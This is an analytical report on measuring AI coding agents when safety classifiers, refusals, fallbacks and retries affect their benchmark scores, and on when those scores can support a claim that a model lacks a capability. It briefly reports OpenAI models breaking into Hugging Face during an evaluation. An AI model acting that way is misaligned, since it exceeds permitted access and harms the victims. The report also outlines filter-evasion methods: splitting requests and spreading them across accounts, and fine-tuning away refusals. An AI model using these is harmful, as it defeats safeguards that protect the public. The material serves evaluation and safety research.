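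Mercor doesn't state its counting rule, but its description suggests that it kept the fallback answers. If so, those answers kept the relaunched product's score from falling further. Opus 4.8 alone scores 45.3% on APEX-SWE, and Fable 5's two June category scores average 65.5%, so the relaunched product lost roughly half of its lead over Opus 4.8.

BridgeBench, a coding benchmark run by BridgeMind, reportedly scored fallback runs as zero. Under that rule, Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9.

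One objection is that this rule exaggerates the loss for most customers. When a filter diverts a run, Claude Code users still get an answer from Opus 4.8, which is often right. Suppose the BridgeBench score is a simple pass rate and Fable 5 still passed 86.2% of the runs it completed alone. A fall to 25.9 would then mean the filters diverted about 70% of runs. If Opus 4.8 passed 60% of those, a made-up but plausible rate, customers would see a score of about 68, a loss of 18 points instead of 60.

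Scoring a refused or rerouted run as zero is still fair for some customers. A developer who uses the plain API without turning on the fallback gets nothing from a refused run. A company that pays twice Opus 4.8's price for Fable 5 may also not want to count Opus 4.8's work as a success. But 25.9 is a poor measure of how well Fable 5 can debug. The model's debugging ability did not decline between June and July. Its score fell by 60 points because of a new classifier, so the lower score mostly reflects the classifier's effect.

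### Retries and best-of-k scoring

Many evaluators give an agent more than one chance. Some repeat a run only when a safeguard stopped it, as *PentestEval* does. Others run every task k times and count it as solved if at least one run passes, which is known as best-of-k or pass@k. Both practices can hide safeguards that act at random.

Say that an agent passes 80% of uninterrupted runs on every task, and that safeguards stop 30% of its runs. The stops may fall at random, or they may hit every run on 30% of the tasks and no others. With independent runs, the results are:

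| Scoring | No safeguards | Random stops | Stops on fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per task | 80% | 56% | 56% |
| Up to three reruns after a stop | 80% | 79% | 56% |
| Best of five runs | 99.97% | 98% | 70% |

With one run per task, a safeguard that stops runs at random looks identical to one that stops runs on a fixed set of tasks. Reruns and best-of-five scoring both hide nearly all of the loss from random stops, but stops on fixed tasks still lower the score by 24 and 30 points, respectively.

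A tester who has several runs per task should publish both the single-run and the best-of-k score. The single-run score is closer to what a customer experiences, while best-of-k is closer to what a patient attacker could get, since the attacker needs only one success. Testers should never compare a best-of-five score for one product with a single-run score for another.

Mercor's results for APEX-Agents, its benchmark of professional tasks, appear to include both kinds of score. The relaunched Fable 5 passed 43.3% of tasks on one attempt but "solved" 243 of 480, or 50.6%. Mercor doesn't define "solved", but the higher figure would fit a count of tasks passed at least once. Both figures hardly changed from June, so retries weren't hiding a new loss in this case.

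Retries would not have helped Caura.ai. It resubmitted four questions on basic genetics and cell biology that Fable 5 had refused, and the model refused all four again on a different day.

Testing software can retry refused requests without the tester noticing. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, handles refusals from Claude models. Inspect's built-in react agent does not retry a refused request by default, while its built-in deepagent retries it up to three times. Two laboratories could run the same model on the same tasks in Inspect and count different numbers of refusals because they used different agents.

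By default, Inspect still scores a run that stops after a refusal, typically as zero. A tester can make refusals visible by setting Inspect to raise an error at each one, but by default the first such error stops the whole evaluation. If the tester has also set Inspect to retry runs that end in errors, it will retry the refused runs too. Refusals can then disappear from the final score unless the tester also keeps a record of the abandoned attempts.

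### What a test report should include

No single rule suits every reader, so a report should give enough detail for others to apply their own. At a minimum, it should include:

- The rule for refusals, the rule for fallbacks, the number of retries, and whether the score comes from one run or the best of several.
- For each task, the number of runs, the number with each kind of intervention, and the number of passes with and without one. The count of passes among the affected runs is easy to forget. For Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, that single number would have replaced a range of almost 16 points with an exact figure.
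- The share of requests that each model served, and the share of runs in which it took part. Inspect logs the model behind every answer, including later answers that go straight to the replacement without a new refusal.
- The access level and the route to the model. Inspect's fallback setting works only with Anthropic's own API. On the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Inspect ignores the setting and shows a warning, so an identical test there would record refusals where the original recorded Opus answers.
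- Whether the test used the model with its safeguards or without them, as Anthropic (2026) notes for each result in its June system card.
- The dates of the runs and the versions of the model, harness and benchmark. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on Artificial Analysis' index in June, and Fable 5.2 later scored 65. But the index had ten tests in June and nine largely different ones by the later date, so the two figures can't show whether the model improved.

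A tester who wants counts by policy area, such as cyber or biology, has to run at least part of the benchmark with the fallback switched off, because Anthropic's API doesn't report which category triggered the original refusal when a fallback succeeds. The dates of the runs with and without the fallback also matter, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers between them.

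## When can a product agent's score support a claim that a model lacks a capability?

A high score from a shipped coding agent is strong evidence that the underlying model has the capability the benchmark tests. The agent got this score with its safeguards on, so they can't explain the result. A tester still has to check that the model hadn't memorised the answers and that a fallback model didn't complete the tasks.

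A low score supports a claim that the model lacks a capability only if safety interventions are too rare to explain the shortfall and the tester otherwise gave the agent a good chance to succeed.

### A threshold of 20%

Suppose a developer decides before a test to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability if it would pass fewer than 20% of runs on a set of exploit tasks. The shipped agent passes 12%, but some of the runs that a safeguard stopped might have passed without it. The tester should therefore compare the 20% threshold with the model's highest possible pass rate, which counts all the stopped runs as passes.

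If safeguards stopped another 15% of runs, the upper limit is 27%. That is above the threshold, so the test doesn't support the claim, though the model may still lack the capability. If safeguards stopped only 5% of runs, the limit is 17%, and the safeguards alone don't undermine the claim. For a product with a fallback, the limit also has to include every rerouted run.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on Cybench show why the upper limit matters. Before account verification, it passed 9.4% of its runs, well under 20%, but it refused all the others, so the upper limit on its score without refusals was 100%. After verification, it passed 87.2%.

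Refusals can't explain Nemotron Super 120B's low score in the Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan tests. It solved 2% of the Easy challenges and refused 3%, so it would have scored only about 5% even if it had solved every challenge it refused. The score still doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, because Nemotron often issued malformed commands in Codex, a harness built for another company's models. It might do much better in a harness that suits it.

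### What the limit assumes

The calculation assumes that the tester detected every intervention. In the example with a 17% limit, 83% of runs look like ordinary failures. If undetected interventions caused 3.6% of those failures, the true limit would be 20%. A tester can check for them by reading a random sample of the failed runs. Finding none in a sample of about 80 would put the hidden rate below 3.6% with 95% confidence, provided that interventions leave a trace a reader can recognise.

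The 3-point margin must also cover chance error. With 200 independent runs, the 17% limit has a standard error of 2.7 points, so its one-sided 95% upper bound would be about 21%, above the 20% threshold. The tester would need about 425 independent runs to bring that bound down to 20%. Repeated attempts at the same few tasks don't count as independent.

The calculation also assumes that the remaining runs elicited the model's capability well, which is usually the larger source of doubt. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench in one harness and 78% in another, a difference of 36 points, which is much larger than a margin of 3 points.

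A score can also depend on how many attempts the agent gets. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic's mid-2025 results on hacking challenges counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, while OpenAI's allowed 12 attempts. An agent with an independent 12% chance of success on every attempt at every task will solve about 78% of tasks at least once in 12 attempts, but an agent that always solves the same 12% of tasks and never the others will still score 12%. A 20% threshold therefore means little unless the developer specifies how many attempts it allows.

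### "It can't" and "the safeguards stop it"

A developer can argue that a product is safe because the model can't carry out an attack, or because the safeguards would stop it. A low product score makes it tempting to merge these arguments, but they need different evidence and fail in different circumstances:

| | Inability argument | Safeguards argument |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | The model without safeguards, with strong elicitation | The product as deployed, against people trying to get past its safeguards |
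| Someone finds a jailbreak | Still holds | Weakens or fails |
| The provider loosens a filter | Still holds | Needs new tests |
| Someone steals the weights | Holds unless further training adds the skill | Fails |

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, treated a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. Anthropic could deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds. If the model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic needed stronger safeguards and a follow-up assessment.

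If an agent passes 12% of exploit tasks and safeguards stop another 15% of its runs, its 88% failure rate is weak evidence either that the agent is safe or that the model lacks the capability. The safeguards let the successful 12% of attacks through. The remaining 73% failed for reasons unrelated to the safeguards, and a better harness might turn some of those failures into successes.

Blocking nearly every benchmark run doesn't show that a product's safeguards would stop an attacker, because benchmark prompts usually don't try to avoid the filters. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes how attackers can split a malicious request into harmless-looking steps or spread it across several accounts. Fable 5's filters flagged nearly every ExploitBench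 attempt, yet UK AISI partly bypassed them within hours.

Testing a safeguard requires people who know both the subject and the usual ways to get past filters, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends that they test the system as customers will get it. The result can go out of date even if the provider changes nothing, because attackers keep developing new techniques. A new model version can also weaken the filters, since probes that read a model's activations usually need retraining for each version.

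Stolen weights come without the provider's classifiers. They still include the model's trained refusals, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that refusal training changes surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities, and that further training can undo it. A blocked benchmark run is therefore no evidence that a stolen model would lack the capability being tested.

For some models, the developer no longer claims that a dangerous capability is missing. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing Astra therefore depends on its safeguards, and a low score on an exploit benchmark in Codex would not support a claim that Astra lacks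 the capability.

Anyone claiming that a model lacks a capability also has to specify which model they mean. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released a specialist security model to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Tests of the publicly available Codex can't show what those customers can do with the specialist model.

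### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers may use other methods, and the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The part on severe risks applies only to the most advanced models. The Code's drafters assumed this part would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

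The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits developers in many cases to "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A product benchmark with many blocked runs can't conclusively rule it out.

The rules on elicitation, which are in an appendix, require tests that minimise under-elicitation and "match both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use context", according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Possible measures include changing the harness, tools, prompts, rate limits and computing budget, and training the model further.

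Testing a shipped agent matches the expected use context very well, because people use the model through that agent. It is a much poorer match for what potential misuse actors could do, since they may get past the filters or steal the weights. A developer who tested only the product would probably meet half of the requirement to match both.

The Code also provides for evaluators to have access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, but most outside testers of Claude Code and Codex don't have that access.

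The *Safety and Security Chapter* applies to providers of models and "not AI systems", so it doesn't directly cover coding agents. A company would not take on these testing duties just by building an agent on another company's model, even if its harness made the model considerably more capable.

### Industry guidance and company frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum describes three stages at which developers often run cyber tests:

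- before they apply any safety measures, to find the model's maximum capability
- after they add safeguards, to see how far these reduce harmful capability
- as close to release as possible, to catch improvements from late training

A shipped agent's score measures performance with safeguards in place, but a claim that a model lacks a capability needs results from a model without them. The report notes that developers' elicitation methods vary so much that their results are hard to compare, though it doesn't discuss testing commercial coding agents.

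It also advises against basing a decision on any single test, because it is still unclear what combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. The members define their cyber thresholds in words, not success rates, so interpreting a figure such as 20% always requires judgement.

One common threshold is whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. An agent that fails when working alone may still give such a person most of what they need. A controlled trial comparing people who have the AI with people who use other tools measures that help more directly.

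METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted seven company policies that address elicitation, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The current versions differ in how detailed they are.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is the least specific about testing. According to its changelog, the company replaced fixed rules in 2024, such as spending 1% of computing power on elicitation, with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries. The 2026 version prescribes no elicitation method and doesn't mention shipped agents as test subjects. Its table of capability thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but has no separate row for cyberattacks.

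For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a strong case that neither access to their products nor stolen weights would make a catastrophic attack much more likely. Tests of a shipped agent can support only the part of that case about product access. For highly automated research, the recommendations also cover malicious employees, who may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the products.

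Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates the two arguments most explicitly, by distinguishing the inherent risk a model would pose without safeguards from the residual risk that remains once they are in place. If a model's inherent risk is assessed as below every threshold, Google DeepMind accepts it for release because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. That is an inability claim, so a score that filters have lowered would be the wrong evidence for it. The framework's definition of misuse covers stolen models as well as deployed ones.

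In these assessments, Google DeepMind tries to use harnesses and computing budgets like those of the systems people will probably build with the model. Those systems could easily include a coding agent, but the framework's section on assessing capabilities has no specific rule for testing finished products.

Google DeepMind's rules for repeating the assessment cover new versions of the model. Improving the harness while keeping the same model might not trigger a new assessment, even though it could raise the success rate above a threshold. The company also monitors its models after release, which might reveal such a change.

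The latest publicly known version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is from April 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the framework's Critical cyber threshold covers what a "tool-augmented model" can do and doesn't name a particular harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

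OpenAI has since put more weight on arguments about safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety cases and several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. OpenAI reviews both the model and the safeguards before each stage of release. This approach is reasonable for a model known to be dangerous, but separate tests are needed to determine what the model can do.

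### Why test the product anyway

An evaluator with access to a helpful-only model still has reason to test the shipped agent, partly because the shipped agent is what ordinary users have. If Claude Code or Codex passes 25% of the exploit tasks with its safeguards on, a claim that the underlying model would pass fewer than 20% is false, even if the helpful-only model scored lower in the evaluator's own test.

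The product's harness may also be better than the evaluator's. Suppose a helpful-only model passes 12% of tasks in a simple harness, and the released model passes 18% in the product. Both scores are below the threshold, but the released model scored higher despite its safeguards, which suggests that the simple harness limited the helpful-only model's score. The evaluator should improve the helpful-only test before claiming that the model lacks the capability.

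Product tests need no special access, so outsiders can repeat them whenever the harness changes. These tests can rarely establish that a model lacks a capability, but they can refute such a claim, perhaps months after it was made at launch.

### The product's harness with a helpful-only model

The best design combines the product's tuned harness with a helpful-only model and switches off the provider's filters.

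Testing the two changes separately isn't enough, because they can reinforce each other. A better harness keeps an agent working for longer and brings it closer to a working exploit, which gives the filters more chances to stop it. Part of the harness's benefit then appears only when the filters are off. In this made-up example, the threshold is again 20%:

| | Released model, safeguards on | Helpful-only model, filters off |
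|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's own harness | 8% | 15% |
| Product's harness | 12% | 24% |

Changing only the harness adds 4 points to the original 8%, and changing only the model adds 7. A tester who added both gains to the original score would predict 19% for the combination and conclude that the model is just below the threshold, but the actual score is 24%.

For this test, the tester should remove any line in the harness's system prompt that restricts security work, turn off automatic fallback, and check the logs to confirm that the intended model answered every request. Davidovich and colleagues sent their products' traffic through OpenRouter, so pointing a harness at a different service is feasible. Outsiders still need the developer to supply the helpful-only model.

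Because helpful-only scores can be too low, the tester should also run the released model with its filters off and use the highest score. If the claim must hold even after someone steals the model, the tester should train the model further on the dangerous tasks, as a thief could. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI, out of seven companies, reported tests of helpful-only models in mid-2025, and neither reported this extra training.

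Testing a model that rarely refuses inside a product harness is also more dangerous than running an ordinary benchmark, because the harness normally lets the agent run commands and often reach the internet. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were running with reduced cyber refusals for an evaluation.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, in sandboxes and virtual machines behind network barriers. An evaluator could run the combined test in a similar environment, but many coding tasks need software or data from the internet. The evaluator would have to provide local copies. Otherwise, the agent may fail because it can't download what it needs, and appear less capable than it is.
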